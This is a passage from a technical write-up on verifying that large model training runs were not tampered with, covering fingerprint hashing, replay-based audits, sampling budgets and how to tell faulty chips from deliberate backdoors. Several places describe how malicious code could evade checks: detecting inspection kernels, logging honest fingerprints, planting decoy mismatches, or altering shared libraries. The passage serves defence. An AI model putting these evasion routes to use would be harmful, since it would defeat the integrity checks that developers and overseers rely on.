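Hashing on the GPU could reduce the cost. *Sentry*, which checks models and datasets after the GPU has loaded them, uses a scheme called LtHash:

LtHash(M₁, …, M_k) = h(M₁) + … + h(M_k) mod q,

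where h is a cryptographic hash of one item and q is a fixed number. The GPU can hash the items in any order, as with XOR, but the attacker can't easily predict how a change to one item will affect the total. Simply XORing the items' SHA-256 hashes would bring back the earlier problem, with 257 possible changes instead of 33. Each item should also include the tensor's name, because otherwise swapping two tensors would leave the total unchanged.

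### Where to compute and keep the fingerprints

A stronger hash doesn't help if the attacker controls the program that computes it. OpGuard's fingerprint kernels use the same GPUs and drivers as the training, and each process holds its log entries in memory before writing them to disk. Malicious code inside one of these processes could compute both the honest and the altered tensor, log the honest one's fingerprint, and pass on the altered one. It could also detect the fingerprint kernels and avoid tampering while they are present.

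A separate machine that the training account can't control should therefore hash each saved checkpoint and store the hash where nobody can change or delete it, before anyone chooses which steps to replay. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that data can change after it is checked but before it is used, so the developer should check the hash again after loading a checkpoint for a replay.

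Publishing the hashes makes them even harder to change later. Donaghy and colleagues released a hash for every training step of OPEN-1B and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone who keeps a copy of the hashes could notice if Gensyn later changed one. The last hash also has to match the model the developer releases, or the log could describe an honest run that produced a different model.

If malicious code switches itself off during the replay, the final hashes still show that the production run differed, but OpGuard can locate the faulty operation only from values saved during production.

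An attacker could also plant a harmless difference early in a step as a decoy. OpGuard's guarantee ends at the first mismatch, and later operations may differ for reasons other than tampering. The developer should therefore remove the first difference and repeat the comparison until the whole step matches.

### A search designed for dishonest parties

Verde performs a similar search between computers whose owners don't trust each other. A client gives the same training job to two providers. If their results differ, a *referee* with little computing power finds out which one is wrong. The method gives the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest and honest providers' machines produce identical bits.

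The first stage finds the first training step where the runs differ. Suppose a run has a million steps and each provider saves 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes to find the first interval that ends differently. Both providers re-run that interval, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, then re-run the first 100-step segment that ends differently, saving a checkpoint at every step. Each provider repeats only 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run, to find the step where the runs first differ.

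In the second stage, the providers repeat that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation. Neither can make up a new list of hashes to fit the dispute, because the step's hash already depends on the original list. The providers compute the step's hash with a *Merkle tree*, which combines the operations' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left.

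The referee now looks at the first operation whose entries differ:

- If the providers ran different operations, the referee checks the model's definition.
- If their inputs differ, the referee checks which input matches the starting checkpoint or the earlier operation that produced it.
- If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee recalculates that one operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that recalculating one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

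In a tamper check, the production stack and the reference could be the two providers, with plain code on an ordinary processor as the referee. All three would need to produce the same bits. The version of RepOps in the Verde experiments produced matching bits only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time, though OPEN-1B later extended it to a cluster.

### Proving a parallel plan correct without running it

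*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks part of the stack before training begins. It proves that the plan for dividing a model among GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the model's single-device definition. The plan lists every operation and data exchange in a training step, including the backward pass.

Suppose one GPU would calculate a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. When two GPUs share the work, each calculates one product, and a communication step adds them. If the plan leaves out that step, the first GPU continues with only a₁b₁. TrainVerify treats the values as symbols and asks a program called a solver whether

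a₁b₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

for all real numbers. It isn't, and the solver can return a counterexample such as a₂ = b₂ = 1. A proof covers every possible input, including rare ones that random tests would miss.

A direct proof for a large model would be far too complicated, so TrainVerify divides the plan into stages and proves each separately. It also shrinks the tensors, since every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula and a proof for small matrices can therefore cover large ones, as long as each sum keeps at least two terms. Lu and colleagues prove that this shortcut is valid for the kinds of operation it covers.

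With these shortcuts, checking a plan for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters on 8,192 GPUs took 8 hours on a machine with 32 processor cores, and checking one for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs took 9 hours. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training systems, and TrainVerify caught each one in under a minute. It also found new errors in nnScaler, the framework it works with. In one, each GPU held only part of a text, but they all numbered their positions from the beginning.

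*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar tool, Scalify, for two of Amazon's frameworks. Scalify also identifies the operation and line of code that caused a difference. It located 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones.

TrainVerify's check would probably detect an attacker removing a communication step from the plan or sending data to the wrong GPUs. But the proof assumes that the single-device definition is correct, so a backdoor in the loss code would appear on both sides of the comparison. It also assumes that every kernel and communication library performs its named operation correctly, so an altered cuBLAS would not affect the proof. The proof does not cover mistakes in managing memory buffers. It also does not cover rounding, because its symbols stand for exact real numbers.

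nnScaler produces both the single-device plan and the parallel one, and TrainVerify doesn't check the program that nnScaler finally generates from the plan. Someone who had compromised nnScaler could give TrainVerify a correct plan and run something else. The method also doesn't apply directly to Megatron-LM, where developers write the parallel code by hand and there is no ready-made plan to check.

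## Deciding how much to re-run, and what it costs

A developer who can replay any step of a training run doesn't have to replay all of them. Suppose an attacker alters a fraction f of the steps and the developer checks k steps at random. Each check misses the tampering with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one altered step is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

For a 95% chance, the developer needs

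k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

checks, rounded up. If a kernel returns wrong products in every step, the first check will reveal it. If it does so in 10% of steps, the developer needs 29 checks. At 1% the number is 299, and at 0.1% it is 2,995.

The length of the run hardly matters as long as f, the fraction of steps altered, stays the same, so 299 checks are enough for a run of 100,000 steps or a million. But length matters a great deal when the attacker alters a fixed, small number of steps. If the attacker alters m of a run's N steps, the chance that k checks miss them all is about (1 − k/N)^m. The table applies this formula to OPEN-1B, Gensyn's auditable language model, which was trained for 80,957 steps.

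| Altered steps | Share of the run | Steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 810 | 1% | 298 |
| 81 | 0.1% | about 2,940 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 21,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 76,910 |

Finding a single altered step means checking 95% of the run, and at that point the developer might as well check everything.

The calculation assumes that checking an altered step always reveals the alteration, which is realistic for an exact comparison but not for one with a tolerance. If half of the altered steps stay within the tolerance, the developer needs 598 checks instead of 299. The attacker also must not know which steps will be checked, so the developer should choose them after the production run has recorded its fingerprints, using a source of randomness the attacker can't influence.

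### Cheaper ways to cover more of the run

An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor by tampering with a single training step. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor needs only a few training examples. For most of OPEN-1B's training, each step contained 1,152 sequences of text, so all of those examples could fit in one step, although later training might weaken their effect.

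A developer can find swapped examples without replaying the model's arithmetic, by running a clean copy of the data loader on ordinary processors and comparing the fingerprint of every batch with that from the original run. The developer then needs random sampling only to detect changes to the computation.

Restarts allow some checks without extra re-running. OPEN-1B's training ran in seven segments because of engineering problems. Each new segment started from a saved checkpoint and repeated some steps of the previous one, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps. Both versions ran on the same stack, so the comparison could reveal only errors that didn't occur the same way twice.

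Evenly spaced checks work better than random ones against an alteration that lasts for many consecutive steps. If an attacker alters 810 consecutive steps of OPEN-1B's run, checking every 810th step from a random starting point is certain to hit one of them, and takes only about 100 checks. But an attacker who learned the starting point could avoid every check.

On a cluster of 48 GPUs, checking one GPU's share of a step takes about a forty-eighth of the compute needed to check the whole step. It works just as well for detecting an altered library that every GPU uses. If only one GPU has been altered, each check is 48 times less likely to include it, so detecting it takes about as much compute overall as checking whole steps.

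### Replaying one step of OPEN-1B

In the main part of OPEN-1B's training, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches per step. Gensyn's audit program processes all 288 batches on one device, adding up the gradients in the same order as the cluster. It then applies the optimizer, and the auditor compares the result with the hash that Gensyn published for that step. The program keeps at most two complete sets of gradients in memory and writes any others to disk.

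Without hashing, Gensyn's RepOps library processed 42,100 tokens per second on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step of 4.7 million tokens, and 2.4 years to replay the run.

Gensyn's solution is to share the work among many auditors, each of whom certifies a few steps. Someone has to coordinate them, because if auditors picked steps at random, 80,957 checks would cover only about 63% of the run, and covering every step would take roughly 960,000. The correct hashes are also public, so an auditor can report a match without having replayed anything, and relying on a list of certified steps means trusting the people who submitted it. A company that checks its own training can avoid both problems by assigning the steps to machines it controls.

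### The missing states between checkpoints

To replay a step, an auditor needs the complete training state from just before it. A hash can confirm that a state is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the state from the hash. Gensyn saved the state only every 100 steps. An auditor can therefore check step 50,001 by replaying that step alone from the checkpoint at step 50,000. To check step 50,038 using only the saved checkpoints, the auditor has to replay 38 steps from the same checkpoint.

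Checking a random step this way means replaying 50.5 steps on average, so checking 299 random steps would mean replaying about 15,100. Some of the replays overlap, which reduces the total to roughly 13,400 steps, or a sixth of the run. This would take about 3,350 H100-hours, compared with 75 if every starting state were available. The extra steps have some value, because each has its own hash to compare.

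Saving the state more often would reduce the extra work but take more storage. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Each takes 2 bytes, plus 8 for the optimizer's two averages, so a complete state is about 16 gigabytes.

| Checkpoint every | Total storage | Average steps replayed per check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 13 terabytes | 50.5 |
| 10 steps | 130 terabytes | 5.5 |
| 1 step | 1,300 terabytes | 1 |

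Another option is to get the missing state from somebody else. Since Gensyn published a cryptographic hash for every step, an auditor can accept a state from any source, even an untrusted one, and check that it matches. In a tamper check, the production stack could regenerate the state before the chosen step at full speed, and the slower reference would then replay only that step. This only works if the production stack can repeat its own training exactly. If the regenerated state doesn't match the recorded hash, the developer has a reason to investigate before running the reference.

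### Who wrote the reference

OPEN-1B's audit is a strong test of whether the published data and recipe produced the published model, but a weaker test of the training software. Training and the audit program both use RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary and that comes from the same company that trained the model. The audit would therefore miss an alteration shared by every version of the library.

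Auditors who use other chips could catch an alteration made only to the Nvidia version. To test RepOps itself, someone would have to write a separate implementation from an exact description of each operation, including the order of additions in every sum.

### What exact repetition costs

The published overheads, listed in the table with their baselines, range from almost nothing to several times the original training time. Rhyner and colleagues collected the figures for Megatron Core (the core library of Nvidia's Megatron), batch-invariant kernels and TBIK. The other figures come from the teams that built or improved the methods.

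| Method | Overhead | Baseline | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic | 2% more time | Non-deterministic execution | Training |
| FlashAttention-3, deterministic | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | Its non-deterministic version | Backward pass of attention |
| CertiSum | 11.8% to 60.5% more time | The same design without exact sums, in MXFP4 | Training step, larger inputs |
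| CertiSum | Up to 1.24 times as fast | Ordinary BF16 training | Training step, larger inputs |
| RepOps in int8 (OPEN-1B) | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | Compiled PyTorch in BF16 | Training, without hashing |
| Hashing the full state (OPEN-1B) | About 6 seconds per step | The same run without hashing | Training |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 1.6 to 2.1 times as long | Non-deterministic execution | Text generation |
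| TBIK | 22% to 63% more time | Non-deterministic execution | Forward pass |

Several of these numbers can't be compared directly, because some describe a single kernel and others a complete training step. If the throughput of attention's backward pass drops by 37.9%, that kernel takes 61% longer. But if it accounts for a tenth of the training time, the whole step takes only about 6% longer. Speeding up a kernel likewise has a smaller effect on the whole. The faster schedules of Qiang and colleagues sped up a complete transformer layer by only about 5% on average, which they say matches ByteDance's experience on thousands of GPUs.

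Most other operations can be made repeatable without slowing training much. A matrix multiplication can vary from run to run only if several processors share the same sum. Training batches are usually large enough to keep every processor busy without this sharing, so turning it off barely slows training. Normalisation and the forward pass of attention typically do each sum on one processor anyway. This is probably how Megatron Core keeps its overhead at 2%.

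Text generation is different because its batches are often small. Kernels may then need to split sums to keep every processor busy, and batch-invariant kernels have less freedom to do this. The slowdown of 1.6 to 2.1 times for Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels is therefore a poor guide to how much they would slow a repeat of an ordinary pre-training run. It is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the model generates text throughout training.

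### The price of matching other hardware

Overhead rises sharply when the bits have to match on different chips. According to Rhyner and colleagues, EasyScale, a system that lets the number of GPUs change during training, has an overhead of under 1% on one type of GPU but 236% across types, for a family of networks used mainly on images.

OPEN-1B's overhead has a similar cause. On one machine, PyTorch reached 40.5% of the GPUs' theoretical speed, while RepOps reached 3.3% in BF16, making it 12.2 times slower. A GPU's fast matrix units add numbers in an order that software can't control, so a library that fixes the order of every addition probably can't use them for BF16. The order doesn't affect the result in int8, so RepOps can use the matrix units there, which narrowed the gap to 6.8 times.

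With six machines, RepOps took only 5.2 times as long as PyTorch. The ratio was lower because the network between the machines was slow, which slowed PyTorch proportionally more, since its arithmetic took less time. On a cluster with a faster network, the ratio would probably stay closer to 6.8.

The network also made the added time for exact communication look small by comparison. In a separate test on six machines, Gensyn's fixed-order method of combining gradients took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for NCCL. On two machines, the difference was only 13%. The method works in pairs, so it is most efficient when the number of machines is a power of two.

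These ratios exclude hashing, which takes about 6 seconds per step however many machines there are. Hashing took up 4.9% of the total time on one machine and 21.4% on six, because the rest of the step became shorter. With hashing included, the six-machine run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Hashing is slow because each GPU's data first has to move to a CPU, and Gensyn plans to hash on the GPU instead.

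A developer could also hash the full state less often. If OPEN-1B had hashed it only at checkpoints, the hashing would have taken about 0.3% of the time. A mismatch would then point to a group of 100 steps rather than a single one, and auditors could no longer verify a state that someone else supplied between checkpoints.

### Why CertiSum is both slower and faster

CertiSum appears twice in the table because it has two reasonable baselines. Rhyner and colleagues compared it with a version that uses the same 4-bit format, MXFP4, but doesn't guarantee exact sums. Relative to that version, the guarantee adds 11.8% to 60.5% to the time of a training step, or 15.4% to 77.3% with smaller inputs. These are the relevant figures for a developer who already trains in MXFP4. A commercial MXFP4 stack might be better tuned than this baseline, which would make the true overhead larger.

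CertiSum is up to 1.24 times as fast as BF16 training, or 1.70 times if the BF16 run is also deterministic. The speedup comes from the shorter number format, so a developer who now trains in BF16 would get it only by switching the production run to 4-bit numbers, which can affect the model's quality. The advantage can disappear with smaller inputs. When several GPUs shared each matrix, CertiSum took 5% to 36% longer than BF16.

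The overhead also depends on the training data. When Rhyner and colleagues switched from educational web pages to source code, CertiSum's step time rose by 16–22%, while the other two versions' step times changed by less than 0.5%. Most of the extra time went on checking sums and recalculating those that might not be exact. A developer should therefore measure the overhead on a sample of the real training data.

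Even the highest of these figures is low for exact arithmetic. Earlier methods did every addition exactly, which made matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

### A budget for a run of 100,000 steps

A slow reference is affordable if it replays only a small part of the run. Suppose the production run has 100,000 steps, and the developer wants to check 1% of them on a reference that takes 5.2 times as long per step on the same hardware. The extra compute is

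0.01 × 5.2 = 5.2%

of the production run. For a run that costs $10 million in computing, that is $520,000. Training the whole model on the reference instead would add 420%, or $42 million. If the production run has to use a deterministic mode so that it can be replayed, that might add another 2%. Small mirrored runs would add little to the bill.

The 5.2% is enough only if the reference has the right starting state for each of the 1,000 steps. The developer can either check ten complete blocks of 100 steps, each starting from a checkpoint, or check 1,000 separate steps and have the production stack regenerate the states in between. The table compares the options against an attacker who alters 100 steps, assuming every comparison is exact.

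| Plan | Extra compute | Chance of detection, altered steps scattered | Chance of detection, altered steps fill one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks of 100 steps | 5.2% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 separate steps, checkpoint every 100 | about 42% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 separate steps, checkpoint every 10 | about 10% | 63% | 63% |

Re-running blocks takes by far the least compute, but it is a poor choice against an attacker who makes every alteration in one short burst. With ten times as many checkpoints, the developer can check separate steps using about 10% of the compute. All three plans would almost certainly catch an alteration active in a random 1% of the steps.

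The 5.2-times slowdown in this example comes from RepOps, but using RepOps to check a PyTorch run would require a tolerance for numerical differences, which lowers the chance of detecting tampering. Simulating the production GPU on a CPU would avoid the need for a tolerance but might be far more than 5.2 times slower, so it would suit checks of single operations better than checks of whole training steps.

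### Storage and engineering time

Storage can become a serious cost for a very large model. At 10 bytes per parameter, as in OPEN-1B, the state of a model with a trillion parameters takes 10 terabytes. Saving it every 100 steps for 100,000 steps would take 10 petabytes, and the plan with a checkpoint every 10 steps would take 100 petabytes.

A developer who checks whole blocks can avoid most of this storage by choosing the blocks during the run. After each block ends and its hashes are safely stored, the developer randomly decides whether to keep the checkpoint the block started from. If each block has a 1% chance of being chosen, the developer keeps about ten checkpoints, or 100 terabytes, and can delete the others once they are no longer needed for restarts. The choice must not be made earlier, because an attacker who knew it could avoid tampering with the chosen blocks.

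Engineering time is harder to estimate. Megatron Core's 2% applies to software that Nvidia has already made repeatable. A company with its own kernels would first have to find and rewrite any that aren't repeatable, then keep the stack repeatable through every update. Zhou and colleagues consider complete determinism too costly for ByteDance's production environment. They also designed OpGuard to need only two runs, the faulty one and a reference, because each replay of a large job occupies many GPUs. A tamper check has the same problem if replaying a step requires the full cluster. OPEN-1B's auditors can replay a step on one device, and a developer who can do the same can run the checks on spare machines while the cluster continues training.

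## Telling tampering from bugs and faulty chips

A mismatch usually has an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or a setting that someone changed without telling anyone. How seriously a developer should take a mismatch depends on how often each innocent cause occurs and what the mismatches it produces look like.

### How often chips go wrong

*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error. Google estimated in its 2023 Gemini report that this happened every week or two during training. Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures.

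*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from ByteDance. A detector that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta's figures work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, points out that measuring the rate of silent errors is a contradiction in terms, so the true rates are probably higher.

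Suppose a company trains for 100 days on 10,000 GPUs. At ByteDance's rate, the run would have about 12 faulty-chip incidents. Nobody knows how common tampering is, but suppose it causes a single mismatch in one run out of a hundred. A hundred runs would then produce about 1,200 mismatches from faulty chips and one from tampering. A chip fault normally starts on one machine, so if the same operation goes wrong on every machine, the developer can rule out nearly all of the 1,200.

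### What a faulty chip looks like

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The healthy machines all produced identical bits, so any difference came from the faulty one. At worst, the errors amounted to 5.1% of the size of the gradient. The pre-training loss stayed nearly identical on both machines, but the parameters drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its partner exactly for 450 steps before drifting.

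Most of the models drifted at a similar speed, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues think that even a small error pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then largely determines how quickly the two models drift apart. If so, a developer can't use the gap between two finished models to work out how large the original error was.

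The damage was usually mild. The models from 14 of the 15 faulty machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy machine. On the other faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning for a question-answering test, and the resulting model scored zero.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Engineers caught only a quarter of the faults before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year, so a long error-free record doesn't rule out a fault. Some GPUs failed only with a particular kernel, number format or range of input values, and a chip that miscalculates only for certain inputs can look a lot like a backdoor with a trigger.

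A faulty chip can also pass the vendor's tests. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, vendor diagnostics detected 30% of the defective GPUs and a common stress test detected 20%. Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic suite detects about 70%. The figures may differ because they come from different sets of GPUs.

OpGuard, ByteDance's debugging system, also has a mode that monitors production jobs continuously. It compares fingerprints only where machines communicate, which adds about 1% to training time. Zhou and colleagues report that it found 21 faulty machines that had all passed the vendors' health checks. Before a job starts, ByteDance removes machines that fail those checks, so the count of 21 can't be used to estimate what share of faults the checks catch.

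### Silent errors in software

Software causes most of the silent errors that people report publicly. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from GitHub. It traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to frameworks, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware, 8% to compilers and the rest to other causes. The researchers picked well-documented cases, and hardware faults probably end up on GitHub less often than bugs do, so these percentages are not failure rates.

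One of the 88 affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs. Some small layers were supposed to stay identical on several GPUs. Because of a bug in the optimizer, only the first GPU clipped the gradients for those layers, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for 10 days. An attacker could have made the same change on purpose.

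Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that finds such errors without a second run. It learns rules from example training programs, such as "these weights should be equal on every GPU", and checks them during training. The researchers reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs. TrainCheck could catch tampering that breaks one of its rules, but altered loss code that runs the same way on every GPU might not break any. If the example programs use an altered library, TrainCheck could also learn rules that treat the altered behaviour as normal.

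Hardware faults can look like software bugs. In one case at ByteDance, a single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts. The program failed about 30 operations later with a tensor shape error, which a programming mistake usually causes. Engineers spent 14 days looking for the cause before they used OpGuard.

### Repeat the step, then move it

The first thing to do after a mismatch is to save the evidence, including the inputs, the wrong output, the checkpoint and a copy of the machine's disk. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that recomputing the latest step can limit the damage from intermittent faults. This is a sensible way to protect a production run, but it could overwrite the only copy of the wrong result. Sending the machine for repair could also destroy evidence of an altered driver.

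The developer then repeats the suspect operation many times on the same machine, using the saved inputs. If the result varies, either the chip is faulty or the operation isn't deterministic. When the operation involves several machines, the developer must also keep the communication settings fixed. Zheng and colleagues note that a failed network card can lead NCCL to change the order of addition, which changes the bits of the result even when the GPUs are healthy.

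A few clean repeats are only weak evidence that a chip is sound. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, the developer would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that gave a wrong result in every replay and others that did so in as few as one replay in 100 million.

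Monitoring a faulty chip can also reduce its errors. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell. Ma and colleagues tested a machine that produced wrong gradients at every step under light monitoring, but very few errors when they compared every part of each layer. They think the extra checks kept the chips less busy. An error that vanishes during an inspection may therefore come from a faulty chip rather than from malicious code that detects the inspection.

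Next, the developer runs the same step on another machine without changing how the work is divided. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, switching from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

ByteDance uses a tool called SDCHunter to do this for a whole cluster. It works as follows:

1. It splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same batches, starting from the same checkpoint.
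2. It compares fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of layers. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, it runs a third copy on spare machines to find out which one is wrong.
3. It removes the suspect machines so that training can resume, usually within an hour.
4. It replays the step on the suspect machines and a healthy group, comparing every layer to find the faulty GPU.

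The comparison in the second step adds less than 4% to the training time. SDCHunter relies on deterministic production training. Zheng and colleagues say that making training deterministic changes the time per step by less than 0.01% at ByteDance.

A tamper check needs one more test, because an altered driver on one machine can look just like a faulty chip. The developer should install clean software on the suspect machine and run a copy of its original disk on an isolated healthy machine. If the error appears on the healthy machine, the software is responsible. If it persists on the suspect machine after the clean install, the chip is probably faulty, though altered firmware (software stored on the device itself) could also be the cause.

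### Swap one component at a time

If every machine gives the same wrong result, the developer can replace one part of the software at a time, such as a kernel, a library or the compiler, and repeat the step from the saved inputs. When a swap removes the mismatch, the developer should put the old part back and check whether the mismatch returns. A swap can change the timing enough to hide a race condition elsewhere. If several unrelated swaps all remove the mismatch, timing is a likely cause.

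A fault that appears on only one type of hardware can still have several causes. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models, which run on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips (InfoQ, 2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which corrupted some outputs. The third was a hidden bug in XLA, the compiler for TPUs, which produced faulty code for approximate top-k, an operation that helps select the next token. This bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

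The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Comparing TPUs with Nvidia GPUs could have shown that something was wrong on the TPUs, but not whether the setting or the compiler was causing it. To find that out, an engineer would have to change the compiler while keeping the same TPUs and settings. These bugs affected models in use, not training, but XLA also compiles training programs.

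### Compare the installed software with a clean build

Once the swaps point to a particular library, the next step is to check whether the installed file was built from the library's published source code. Hatta explains that publishing the source doesn't protect users from a compromised build server unless someone can independently check that the program matches the source.

The developer fingerprints the file that the training process loaded. Two separate machines then build the same version from reviewed source code, with the same compiler and settings as the original. If the two new builds differ from each other, perhaps because the build process stores the date or a folder name in the file, the developer has to fix that first.

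If the new builds match each other but not the installed file, someone may have altered that file, or the supplier may have used a different compiler setting or added an undocumented patch. The developer should therefore examine the parts that differ. If the new builds also match the installed file, the cause is probably in the source code, unless the compiler itself is compromised. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can detect a compromised compiler.

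For closed libraries such as cuBLAS, the developer can still compare the installed file with a copy obtained from the vendor by a different route. This would reveal a change made after the file left the vendor. Triton and XLA generate kernels while the program runs, so these kernels aren't in any installed file. The developer has to save the generated code and compare it with what a clean machine produces from the same input.

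### Find out who changed what

By this point, the developer should have a specific file, setting or line of code to investigate. The change history should show who added it, what reason they gave and who approved it. The developer should also check whether the version on the cluster is the one the reviewer saw. The history identifies only an account, which someone else may have stolen, so the developer should check the login records too.

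The race condition that ByteDance's engineers spent five days on came from a public change to PyTorch in 2018, with the stated purpose of making some kernels more efficient. A bug introduced by an old, public change with a sensible purpose is probably an honest mistake. Code that hides its own effects is much more suspicious. For example, the backdoor that Li and colleagues built left its own activity out of the reported loss, which an ordinary bug would be unlikely to do. Deleted logs and a package with no matching source code are also warning signs.

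### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Common innocent cause | Tampering that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The result varies on one machine only | Faulty chip | Altered driver or firmware on that machine |
| The result varies on every machine | Race condition or changing order of addition | A deliberate source of variation, added to make exact checks fail |
| The error moves with a copy of the disk | Outdated or badly configured software | Altered software on that machine |
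| Every machine gives the same wrong result | Software bug or wrong setting | Altered library, kernel or model code |
| The error appears on only one vendor's chips | Compiler bug or different rounding | Altered software for those chips |
| The error appears only for certain inputs | Rare bug or faulty chip | Code with a hidden trigger |
| All replays agree, but the production record differs | Intermittent fault, or a faulty machine missing from the replays | Code that was active only in production, or an edited record |
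| Two clean builds agree, but the installed file differs | Different compiler setting or undocumented patch | Altered file |

### Why the numbers can't show intent

Every pattern in the table has both an innocent and a malicious explanation. If a kernel drops some rows of a gradient, the result is the same whether a programmer forgot them or left them out on purpose.

A pattern can still make tampering more or less likely:

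odds of tampering after = odds before × P(pattern | tampering) / P(pattern | innocent cause).

If a pattern is ten times as likely under tampering as under an innocent cause, seeing it multiplies the odds of tampering by ten. But an attacker who knows what ordinary faults look like can imitate one, which brings that ratio close to 1. The developer then learns almost nothing about intent from the pattern and has to rely on the code, the change history and any evidence that someone tried to hide the change.

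Anthropic's users had a similar problem when its models gave worse answers. The company denied ever reducing model quality because of demand or server load and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users who saw only the answers could not check this, because a deliberate reduction could have looked the same.

The developer can protect the model before knowing whether someone caused the problem deliberately. ByteDance removes suspect machines, resumes training from a verified checkpoint, and looks for the exact cause later. The same approach works for suspected tampering, as long as the developer keeps the machines and software isolated as evidence.

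### What a match leaves open

A match shows only that two runs produced the same values, or close enough, at the points compared. It can't reveal changes to components that both stacks share, or to shared data and settings, such as an altered learning rate in a configuration file. The developer has to check the data and settings separately, for example by tokenizing the original documents again and comparing the configuration with the approved version.

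Someone could also alter the comparison tool to report a match whatever the data, and even an unaltered tool can miss errors. SDCHunter detected 91% of the errors that Zheng and colleagues inserted to test it. A developer can run a similar test by having a colleague secretly change a few saved values and checking whether the tool reports the changes. Running a second, separately written tool on a machine outside the training cluster gives more protection.

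An alteration may also have been active only under conditions that the check did not reproduce. No test can cover every condition in a large production run, so the general remedy is to check randomly chosen production steps against the reference, using the values saved when those steps ran.
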